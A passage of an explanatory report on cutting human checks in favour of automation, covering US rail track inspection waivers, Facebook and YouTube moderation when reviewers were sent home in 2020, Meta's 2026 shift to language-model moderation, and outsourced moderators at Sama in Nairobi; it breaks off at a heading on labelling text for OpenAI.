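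Derailments have not settled the matter either. The union said there were three on Union Pacific's waiver lines in little more than a month, while Union Pacific said in September, in *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026), that the track had caused none of them. Both statements can be true, since faulty wheels and crew mistakes also cause derailments. But five months is a short time to judge by. If these lines would normally have two track-caused derailments a year, for example, the chance of having none in five months would be about 43%. Even if the cut had raised the risk by half, the chance would still be about 29%.

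Four derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026 are also weak evidence against the waiver. Two happened after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect there, but the company told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced inspection visits in the region. As the FRA pointed out in its decision, a good safety record on lines where visits have not been reduced would not show that fewer visits are safe.

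### Complementary checks or a cheaper railway

The railways say that if machines check the track geometry, inspectors can spend more time on switches and other equipment that needs a person. According to Railway Supply's *Automated railroad track inspections reshape safety rules*, Norfolk Southern reported improvements during its test even in areas that the machine could not detect. Fewer visits also mean that inspectors spend less time among moving trains. An analysis by the railways' own research arm, quoted in Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*, found that inspectors' time on the track fell by about a quarter after visits were halved to one a week. Because their time fell by less than the number of visits, some of the saved time probably did go into other work on the track.

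After the decision, Cardwell said the waiver put cost cutting ahead of safety. His union, BMWED, backs the Secure Tracks Act, a bipartisan bill that would write the twice-weekly visits into law. The union's best argument is that the railways never needed permission to use the machines. Every large freight railway was already running them, and the rules set no upper limit on how often, so the waiver's main practical effect is to permit fewer visits.

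The railways' association openly lists efficiency among the benefits, but that motive alone doesn't show that the cut in visits is unsafe, and the union has jobs to protect. The argument that human and machine checks complement each other supports fewer visits only if inspectors spend the saved hours on the defects that machines miss. None of the waiver's 14 conditions requires that, so a railway could cut visits, reduce its staff and still comply.

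The FRA could learn much more by choosing the lines differently. It could take pairs of similar lines, run the machine monthly on both, and randomly choose one line in each pair to keep its second weekly visit. Its own inspectors could then count the bad ties, joints and switches on each line. Instead, its first-year review will have to rely largely on the railways' own reports from lines they picked.

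## Facebook and YouTube without most of their moderators in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic led Facebook and YouTube to send home the content moderators who decide whether posts break their rules. Within days the companies had lost most of their human checks, whereas the railways are cutting theirs gradually, on lines they chose. For months afterwards software did far more of the moderation, and the companies' quarterly reports give a rough picture of the results.

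### How a post reaches a moderator

Users and software flagged more than three million items a day on Facebook. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, counted about 15,000 people who reviewed posts on Facebook and its subsidiary Instagram, and about 10,000 who did so for YouTube and Google's other products. Most of Facebook's reviewers worked for outside contractors.

A post can enter the process when a user reports it or when a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories such as allowed and forbidden, flags it. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) describes what Facebook does next. If the software rates a post as nearly certain to break the rules, it may remove the post without human review. Doubtful posts go into a queue, which the software ranks by how fast each post is spreading, how much harm it could do and how likely it is to break a rule.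 A moderator then takes the post down or leaves it up. Users can normally appeal a removal, and a person then looks at the post again.

The moderator's decision also becomes a training example for the classifier. For some kinds of post, such as images of child abuse, software then finds and removes identical or nearly identical copies, so one decision can take down many posts.

Moderators also help to measure what the process misses. They review a sample of what users viewed, and the company uses the results to estimate prevalence, the share of views that went to posts breaking the rules. In the third quarter of 2020, the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook was 0.10% to 0.11%, or 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. Unlike a count of removals, prevalence reflects the posts the company failed to catch. Appeals help to identify harmless posts that were removed by mistake. Outsiders need both measures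 to judge a platform, because a company can improve either one by letting the other get worse.

Facebook made many moderation mistakes even with its full staff. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, which Barrett calculated as 300,000 mistakes a day. The workload helps explain this. If people had reviewed all three million items a day, a moderator working five days a week would have had about 280 a shift, or less than two minutes for each.

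### Sending the reviewers home

On 16 March 2020 Facebook announced that it would send all its contract reviewers home on full pay. According to its running log of pandemic measures (Facebook, 2020), the company said at first that there might be some extra mistakes but predicted no noticeable effect on users. Three days later, it expected more mistakes and slower reviews, and said that it would never get to some of the posts that users reported.

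Some contractors worked from home, but Facebook didn't allow this for some of the work, for safety, privacy and legal reasons. Full-time employees took over the most serious subjects, including child safety, terrorism and suicide. In late April the company began asking a small number of contractors to return to their offices voluntarily.

Google gave a similar warning about YouTube in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices*. It explained that its software was less accurate than its reviewers because engineers had set it to flag videos that *might* break the rules. That setting is sensible when a person then checks each video, but without reviewers, the software removes videos it was only meant to flag for review.

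The shutdown is a natural experiment, an event that sharply changes one factor for reasons unrelated to what is being studied. Facebook sent its moderators home because of the pandemic, not because its software was ready to replace them. But the pandemic also changed what people posted, which makes the effect of losing moderators harder to isolate.

### What happened to Facebook's removals

The table shows how many items Facebook acted on, usually by removing them, in each of the first three quarters of 2020. The reviewers left two weeks before the end of the first quarter, and by August many had returned to work, mostly from home.

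| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,400 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
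| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |

Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice-president responsible for this work, blamed the shortage of reviewers for the falls in the first three rows. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, he explained that in these categories the company relied heavily on people, both to review posts and to improve the software that finds copies. This helps to explain why the falls were so steep. If moderators look at fewer new images, the software has fewer to search for, and copies of the images they miss stay up as well.

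Rosen credited the rise in hate speech removals to better software. Facebook had extended its automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved its detection of hate speech in English. In the second quarter it added Burmese. The share of removed hate speech that the company found before any user reported it rose from 89% to 95%.

In November 2020, when Facebook was making moderators return to the office, more than 200 of its workers wrote in an open letter that the company's attempt to rely on automation had "failed". They said algorithms could not respond quickly enough to self-harm or child abuse, as Michigan Public (2020) reported. The workers were in a dispute over their own safety, but Instagram's figures on self-harm and child abuse support them.

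### YouTube removes more

With few reviewers available, YouTube chose to let its software remove more videos, knowing that some would be harmless. It explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that the alternative was to remove only what reviewers had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

YouTube removed a record 11.4 million videos in the second quarter. Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million for the quarter before, while TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million. YouTube accepted even lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, and removals for extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. The extra child safety removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

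| YouTube | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Owners appealed against a little under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed in the second. For comparison, Google (2022) reported that about 29,000 of 271,000 appeals (11%) succeeded in July to September 2022.

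The appeals do not show how many of the 11.4 million removals were wrong. The 161,000 reinstated videos are 1.4% of the total, which is a minimum because many people never appeal. If the other removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share would be 50%, but people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Reviewing a random sample of the removed videos would have narrowed this range.

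YouTube said that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that its software has flagged. If YouTube removed most such videos in the spring of 2020 instead, it must have wrongly removed millions, far more than the appeals show.

YouTube limited the damage by adding staff to handle appeals. It also gave no strikes, which can lead to a channel's removal, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke its rules. Most of the removed videos had few views, if any. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 42% had none and another 24% had ten at most. By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back.

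### The choice of threshold

Moderators spend most of their time on posts the classifier scores as doubtful. When the moderators leave, the company has to decide what to do with these posts. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, of which 400 break the rules, and that moderators are right nine times in ten. The error rate is roughly the one Zuckerberg admitted, and the other numbers are invented.

| What happens to the 1,000 doubtful posts | Rule-breaking posts left up | Harmless posts removed | Total removed |
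|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators decide each one | 40 | 60 | 420 |
| The company leaves them all up | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| The company removes them all | 0 | 600 | 1,000 |

With the same posts, software and shortage of moderators, the number of removals can fall to nothing or more than double, depending on how a platform handles posts its software is unsure about. Facebook usually removed posts only when its software was nearly certain and queued the rest for review, so doubtful posts stayed up if nobody reached them. YouTube took down many of its doubtful videos.

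Whether to remove a post depends on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose leaving up a rule-breaking post does *k* times as much harm as removing a harmless one, and a given post has a probability *p* of breaking the rules. Leaving it up then has an expected harm of *pk*, and removing it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Removal is better when *pk* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/(1 + *k*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the company should remove any post that is more likely than not to break the rules. If leaving up a rule-breaking post is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10%.

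YouTube's treatment of extremism and child safety fits this reasoning, because a company that thinks missed videos are much worse in those areas should accept more wrong removals there. By the same logic, Facebook should have removed more posts about suicide, but it removed fewer. One reason may be that wrong removals also do harm there, since a post about self-harm can be a plea for help or an account of recovery. The other is that lowering a threshold affects only posts that the software has found. If the software works by matching copies of images that people have already judged, a lower threshold will not find new images.

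So the two companies made largely opposite mistakes, though Facebook's software also removed harmless posts. Barrett describes how its system for blocking people who profiteered from the virus flagged volunteers sewing masks for doctors and nurses. The clearest contrast is in child safety, where removals doubled on YouTube and halved on Instagram in the same quarter. The categories differ, however, because YouTube's covers dangerous dares as well as abuse.

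### Fewer appeals and no prevalence

Facebook cut back its checks on removals while relying more on software. Users could still say that they disagreed with a removal, but the company warned in March that it probably would not review the post again. Rosen wrote in August that staff had reviewed many of these complaints and restored posts where appropriate. Formal appeals nonetheless fell close to zero in every category on Facebook, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020).

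Instagram had no appeals at all in the second quarter. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that in the first quarter, Instagram had restored about 16,200 posts removed as child nudity or exploitation after their owners appealed. In the second quarter it restored 10. If the software and the remaining reviewers were wrong as often as before, nearly 8,000 harmless posts stayed down, and their owners were wrongly linked to one of the worst offences on the platform.

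EFF also compared terrorism removals on the two platforms. In the second quarter, Instagram restored only 70 posts while Facebook restored 533,000, which EFF attributed to Facebook's users being able to appeal. Appeals don't explain the gap, because Facebook restored those 533,000 posts without one. The company must have found the mistakes itself, and the large number suggests that it undid one or more faulty automatic removals in bulk, since a bad entry in a matching system removes every copy of a post while a moderator's mistake affects one post at a time.

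Facebook also could not calculate the other check, prevalence, for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity in the second quarter. Rosen said this was because the company had put removing harmful posts ahead of measuring them. That choice is defensible in an emergency, but Facebook acted on 41% less violent content that quarter, and without the prevalence figure nobody could tell whether users saw less of it or Facebook caught less of it. Barrett mentions that Facebook had suggested governments oversee prevalence. A regulator relying on it would have had no figure for these two categories in the quarter when it most needed one, unless the law also required the company to keep enough staff to measure it.

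Some outsiders read the removal counts as if they measured harm. Fortune's August article *Hateful posts on Facebook and Instagram soar* (Abril, 2020) treated the 22.5 million removals as evidence that users were posting more hate, but better detection would have produced the same number. Civil rights groups complained that the counts meant less without prevalence figures (The Jakarta Post, *Facebook removed 7 million posts in Q2 for false coronavirus information*, 2020).

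Facebook published its first prevalence figure for hate speech in November 2020, too late to show what had happened in the spring. By the end of the year, prevalence had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*, attributed the fall mainly to changes in how Facebook ranked posts in users' feeds. Removals contributed less, which is another reason not to judge the platform by them.

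### What else changed that spring

The fall in Facebook's action on suicide and self-injury posts attracted the most attention, but it is the weakest evidence of the effect of losing moderators. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) shows 5 million actions in the last quarter of 2019, before the pandemic, and 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020. The reviewers were absent for only about two of that quarter's 13 weeks. Even if Facebook had taken no action in those two weeks, its rate over the other 11 would give only about 2 million for a full quarter. Most of the fall from 5 million therefore had some other cause. The 5 million was double the previous quarter's figure, so it may have been a spike.

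Such jumps happen for dull reasons. In a press call in February 2021, published as *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), Facebook explained a drop in one category by a fault in its matching software and the end of a burst of viral posts. Neither had anything to do with staff. The company also corrected some of its 2020 figures later, including the count for suicide and self-injury on Facebook, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*. (Facebook's parent company has since renamed itself Meta.)

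Instagram provides better evidence. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* (2020) attributed a 40% increase in action on suicide and self-injury posts to recent improvements in its detection software, but the next quarter's total fell by 79%. A shortage of posts is unlikely to explain the fall, because people were using Facebook's apps more than ever. As reviewers came back in the third quarter, the total returned to 1.3 million, and action on child exploitation also returned to its old level. This recovery is much more convincing evidence of the reviewers' effect than the fall alone.

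Staffing alone cannot explain the size of the rebound. In the last quarter of 2020, Instagram acted on 3.4 million suicide and self-injury posts, more than twice as many as before the pandemic. Rosen attributed the increase to more reviewer capacity, but also wrote that Facebook was still slowly regaining its workforce. If fewer reviewers acted on more than twice as many posts, then software, priorities or the number of posts must also have changed.

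Hate speech removals on Facebook rose instead. They had already grown from 5.7 million to 9.6 million in the first quarter, mostly before reviewers went home, and they reached 22.5 million in the second. They fell only slightly, to 22.1 million, in the third quarter as reviewers returned, then rose to 26.9 million in the fourth. This fits Rosen's explanation that the software had improved, but a permanently lower threshold for removal would produce the same pattern. There were too few appeals in the spring to tell the two explanations apart.

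YouTube's numbers are easier to interpret because the company announced its choice in advance and its appeals process kept running. Some of the extra removals may reflect extra uploads during lockdown, but more uploads alone would not explain why the success rate of appeals doubled.

### What research adds

The public evidence on the spring of 2020 consists mostly of these company totals. A later study isolates the effect of automatic removal, though not of losing reviewers. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) examined 412 million Facebook comments. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares comments that scored just above the threshold for automatic action with those just below it. The two groups are nearly identical, so a difference in how their writers later behave is probably due to the removal.

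Facebook users broke the rules less after the platform deleted their comments. They also commented less for a while, but the drop in rule-breaking lasted longer. Hiding a comment had little effect. If the same is true of posts, leaving rule-breaking posts up during a staff shortage also weakens deterrence, so the harm can continue after the shortage ends. The study is less relevant to YouTube's mistake, because it did not test how deletion affects users who did nothing wrong.

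Barrett took the companies' warnings about their own software as evidence that they still needed people, and urged them to double the number of moderators and employ them directly. The 2020 figures support the need for people to moderate content about suicide and child exploitation, but are little help in judging the recommendations, because losing most moderators is very different from doubling their number. Facebook drew a different lesson, and in August 2020 King and Gotimer announced that software would make the first pass on more posts of every kind. Moderators would see fewer reports of minor violations that hardly anyone was viewing, and would spend more time on appeals and on checking the software. Meta went much further in 2026, when it began replacing reviewers with language models.

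Appeals were slow to recover. In November 2020 a Facebook user in India shared an interview from a Punjabi-language channel with a caption criticising the ruling party and a Hindu nationalist organisation. One person reported the post, a human moderator wrongly removed it under the rules on dangerous organisations, and Facebook restricted the user's account. Facebook then told the user it could not review an appeal because of COVID-19. It restored the post only after the Oversight Board, the body it had set up to rule on difficult cases, selected the case. The board asked Facebook to return human review and appeals to their earlier levels and to publish its error rates by country and language.

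## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with AI in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram, and would rely less on the outside companies that supply its content moderators. It published early test results in which the AI did parts of the reviewers' job better. Meta had lost most of its reviewers within days in 2020 because of the pandemic, but in 2026 it chose to do without many of them.

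The new systems use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Older classifiers often misjudge satire and new slang. Meta expects language models to interpret context better and work in more languages, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The models still depend on hidden labour. Meta trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting.

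### A faster change than Meta announced

In May 2025, Meta said that language models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). Meta was also using them to screen out posts it was "highly confident" were harmless before they reached reviewers. That year its contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona, citing the end of its contract with Meta. A union sued in September 2026, calling the layoffs retaliation against workers who had asserted their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of those dismissed had begun legal action over pay.

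In March 2026 Meta promised to shift review work from people to AI over "the next few years", and only where AI had beaten its existing methods in every test. By June language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to the Financial Times report cited in Wallace (2026), *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Some of this shift may have happened before March, but the pace was still much faster than the announcement suggested. The Financial Times' sources put the savings at billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that cost is the reason.

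Meta's 90% target is a share of requests, but some headlines, such as that of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presented it as a cut in staff. The requests that still reach people will probably be the hardest. If a hard case takes four times as long as an easy one, the hardest 10% of requests take up 31% of the reviewing time. A company that cut its reviewers by 90% would then have about a third of the people it needed.

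Meta also cut its own staff. On 20 May it laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, including some on the teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), reported that executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round of cuts the night before the first. By then internal data suggested that AI agents were not bringing the expected gains. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026) reported that changes to Meta's code had risen 220% in a year, while new or updated features that reached users had risen only 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks had risen 40%. These figures describe software engineering, so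 they are not evidence about moderation, but they suggest that output alone is a poor measure of automation.

On 25 November the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who described "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff. The employees said the AI often missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts it should have left up, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). Users also found it harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake. Meta rejected the criticism.

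### What the models do better

Much of the work suits software. In one of Meta's tests, someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step would look harmless to a reviewer, but the software flagged the combination as a break-in. Meta says its systems also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which a review team had caught. It says the systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

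When Meta used AI against accounts posing as celebrities, user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. This result is stronger than the others because it is based on user reports rather than Meta's own judgement of which decisions were right.

In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues mentioned other possible benefits of AI, namely fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users, and a scale that human review cannot match. They also hoped that AI would spare reviewers some of the worst material. Meta lists repetitive review of graphic content among the tasks it wants to hand over. Sparing reviewers this work is a serious argument for automation, although they may also lose their wages.

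The human alternative was never very good either, as the error rate that Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 shows.

The European Commission doubts that Meta has done enough about fraud, the area where Meta's test results look strongest. On 3 December 2026, its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) described millions of scam advertisements that had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission listed better training and resources for human reviewers among the possible remedies. Its findings cover four annual risk assessments, so they mostly describe the period before Meta introduced its new AI systems.

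### What "13% fewer mistakes" measures

As its main evidence, Meta says that, on average, its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against rule-breaking posts and finds 10% more actual violations.

Both figures are relative. If reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would leave 8.7 wrong. If they find 70 of every 100 violations, 10% more would be 77. At Facebook's 2020 volume of three million items a day, the drop from 10 mistakes to 8.7 would prevent 39,000 mistakes daily.

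But Meta's statement did not specify which languages or kinds of post the tests covered, or whether "mistakes" included wrong decisions to leave a post up as well as wrong removals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company checks a model's decisions against those of its "most experienced reviewers". That is a sensible standard, but the score then measures agreement with those reviewers, so it means much less where they would disagree among themselves, as they might over satire.

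If the model makes over 60% fewer mistakes than people on sexual solicitation but only 13% fewer overall, its advantage must be below 13% in some other areas, and it may do worse than people in some of them. This assumes that the two results come from comparable tests, which is uncertain.

It isn't clear which model produced the scores. In June, the Financial Times reported both percentages and said Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. In November, Meta gave the same percentages as the results of its "latest tests". A different model would be unlikely to get exactly the same scores, so the figures may describe a system Meta no longer uses or tests it has not repeated.

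Meta also publishes its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June. In the third quarter of 2025, it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Precision held up on Facebook and probably rose on Instagram while half of the reviews were shifting to language models. This is fairly good evidence that the change has not made removals much less accurate overall.

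Facebook still made about 36.5 million wrong removals in that quarter of 2025, according to Particle News. Meta prefers to say that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all posts, but most posts are never candidates for removal. About one in 11 of the posts Facebook does remove should have stayed up.

### How a good average can hide a bad language

The table uses invented numbers to show how the employees' complaints could be right even if Meta's average is accurate. It assumes a million decisions, 5% of them in a language with few speakers on the platform, and reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time in every language.

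| | Decisions | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large languages | 950,000 | 95,000 (10%) | 76,000 (8%) |
| Small language | 50,000 | 5,000 (10%) | 11,000 (22%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 87,000 (8.7%) |

The model makes exactly 13% fewer mistakes overall, but its error rate in the small language has more than doubled. That language accounts for only 5% of decisions, so the 12-point rise in its error rate adds just 0.6 points to the average, and a small improvement in the large languages more than makes up for it.

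Speakers of small languages could also benefit. Meta says that its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. If nobody was reviewing posts in a language, a model that is wrong 22% of the time may be better than no review. However, the 98% figure does not measure accuracy. Meta's rule that AI must beat its existing methods in all tests would protect speakers of small languages only if Meta tests each language separately.

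### One mistake repeated

Human reviewers also make mistakes, but different ones. Suppose a million harmless posts each contain one of 100 slang phrases, with 10,000 posts per phrase. If reviewers wrongly remove 10% of the posts at random, each phrase loses about 1,000 posts. A model that misreads ten of the phrases has the same error rate, but it removes every post containing them, so people can no longer post those phrases at all.

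Repeated errors also weaken appeals. If two reviewers with 10% error rates judge a harmless post independently, the chance that both get it wrong is 1%. If the same model makes both decisions with the same reasoning, the chance stays near 10%. A majority vote of three independent reviewers would be wrong 2.8% of the time, but running one model three times helps much less.

Reviewers' mistakes are not fully independent, because reviewers learn from the same manuals and may share the same prejudices. A model's mistake is also easier to correct in bulk once somebody has found it, but finding it is harder when fewer people look at the posts.

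Meta said in March 2026 that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users could often appeal only through more AI. Meta may use software for the first stages of an appeal and a person for the last, but then human review helps only users who reach the last stage.

Several large errors in 2025 and 2026 consisted of repeated mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals in late 2025. In Brazil's 2026 presidential election, the campaign of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained that Meta's automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in comments about the rival candidate. It also accused Meta of restricting the reach of Lula's posts. Meta blamed technical errors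 and denied treating the candidates unequally.

On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of its day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of activity, then said the next day that its security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles in bursts. Wallace's account makes clear that this was an automatic defence of the network, so it is weak evidence about language models as moderators. But it does show that a quick correction helps little when timing matters. In its filing to Brazil's electoral court, Meta promised human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts, which few other users can expect.

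### Who checks the model

People used to supply the reference labels, the decisions Meta treats as correct when it measures its own performance. In March, Meta said it had begun using AI to help estimate prevalence and that its next reports would reflect the change.

Changes in labelling can move measured prevalence a lot. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which altered how they labelled the sample. In the first half of 2026, prevalence for the same category on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Meta may well be right, but the fall is about the size of the earlier shift in measurement, and it appeared in the first report after Meta said it would use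 AI in measuring prevalence. Meta should show how much of the fall remains when people label the sample.

Checking a model with a similar model is risky because both may make the same mistakes. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 removals are wrong. If the checking model was trained on the same past decisions and shares two-thirds of the first model's mistakes, it will flag only 30. The company would then report that 97% of its removals were correct, when only 91% were. Chatbot developers who use one model to score another face the same problem.

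A proper check would take a modest amount of human work. A random sample of 400 decisions can measure an error rate of 22% to within about four percentage points, which would easily reveal the gap in the table above. Doing this for 100 languages takes 40,000 decisions. At 280 items a shift, the rate Facebook's moderators would have needed to meet in 2020, having three people label each item independently would take about 430 shifts in total. Testing each rule separately would take several times as many, which Meta could still afford. The sample would have to include posts that the model had cleared as harmless, since no reviewer sees those.

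Suitable people would be harder to find. Meta needs experienced reviewers who know the language, its slang and the current rules, and people gain that experience by reviewing. If Meta keeps a small group of experts but hires few beginners, it will have trouble replacing the experts when they leave. Past appeal decisions won't solve this, because they go out of date as slang and rules change. Meta plans to strengthen its own specialist team, so it may have foreseen part of the problem.

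### Outside checks

Aswad and colleagues asked Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also called for regular audits and independent oversight, whether people or machines do the moderating. An October 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, quoted by Wallace, found that platform companies had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how they test them.

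The EU's Digital Services Act already requires part of this. For each official EU language, the largest platforms must report how many moderators they have and the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Meta did not break down its 13% figure this way. The act also forbids platforms to decide users' complaints by automated means alone, so a European whose account Meta has wrongly disabled has a right to human involvement that most Meta users lack.

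These reports cover only the EU's 24 official languages, which leaves out Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. The platforms measure their own error rates, and a headcount by language does not show how many decisions each moderator makes. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta cited the EU's reporting duties when it cut its global enforcement reports from four a year to two. The figures are still broken down by quarter, but outsiders wait longer to see them at a time when the system is changing fastest.

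Users can also act as a check. In November 2026 Meta settled a case under the act by agreeing to let people in the EU report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). Easier reporting will expose more of what the software misses, as long as the same software doesn't also review the reports.

### TikTok and Twitter

TikTok made comparable cuts in 2025. It moved to close a team of about 150 moderators in Berlin, who went on strike, and told several hundred staff in London that their jobs were at risk. The company said that automated systems already removed more than 85% of the posts it took down for breaking its rules, a figure that does not measure how many of the decisions were right. TikTok was also moving some of the work to other European offices and outside contractors, so AI was replacing only part of these moderators' work.

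Twitter, now X, cut much further, removing much of the staff that dealt with abuse after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. APC reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that the use of slurs for gay men then rose by 58% and slurs for transgender people by 62%. X sued the group, and a court dismissed the case in 2024. The rise is probably real, but the cuts were not the only possible cause, because Musk also restored suspended accounts, sold verification badges and described moderation as censorship. Platforms that lose moderators but keep their rules might do better.

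Meta's own record is hard to interpret because the company has also changed its rules. It adopted a less restrictive approach to moderation in January 2025, more than a year before it announced the move to AI. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the same campaign group found hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta reported steady prevalence in most categories, but prevalence counts only posts that break the current rules. If Meta now permits many of these comments, a moderator or model that leaves them up has made no mistake, and prevalence can stay flat while users see far more abuse.

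## Outsourced moderators and data labellers in Nairobi

Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Kenya and Uganda, is one of the best-documented contractors that have supplied Meta's human reviewers. From 2019 until March 2023, its staff in Nairobi moderated Facebook posts from sub-Saharan Africa. For a few months from November 2021, another group there labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Sama calls itself an "ethical AI" company, and its late founder, Leila Janah, wanted to offer poor people work rather than aid.

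### A shift moderating Facebook

*Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022), a TIME magazine article, draws on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees and on contracts, payslips and emails. Nearly 200 moderators covered at least 11 African languages. Sama recruited them from across the continent, and two said they had answered advertisements for call centre agents. Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, learned what he would be moderating only after he had moved to Kenya and signed a confidentiality agreement.

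Moderators logged in to Facebook's software, which timed them on each item. The items included murders, rapes, suicides and child sexual abuse. Sama's target was an average of 50 seconds per item, and could range from 36 to 70 depending on workload and staffing. A moderator averaging 50 seconds would review 576 items in eight hours of work, or 800 at 36 seconds. A more senior "quality analyst" rechecked some decisions. Moderators had to match the analyst's decisions at least 84% of the time, including the reason for any removal.

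Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan moderated for Sama and later gathered accounts from more than 15 former colleagues for *Content moderation* (2024), part of the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers study their own workplaces. About 20 moderators per language worked in four overlapping shifts that covered the whole day and night. If each worked 40 hours a week, fewer than five on average would have been on duty at a time. Moderators earned a bonus of about $100 a quarter, before tax, if their accuracy stayed at 90% or above. They had an hour's break in which to eat, fetch water and use the toilet.

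Kenyan moderators took home about $1.46 an hour, and foreign moderators about $2.20 including a relocation bonus. Moderators were supposed to get at least an hour of "wellness breaks" a week, but some said they had to beg for them. A former counsellor told Perrigo that managers repeatedly refused requests for breaks for productivity reasons. Most of the moderators Perrigo interviewed distrusted the counsellors, and some of Gebrekidan's colleagues thought the counsellors were there to spy on them.

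### A shift labelling text for OpenAI

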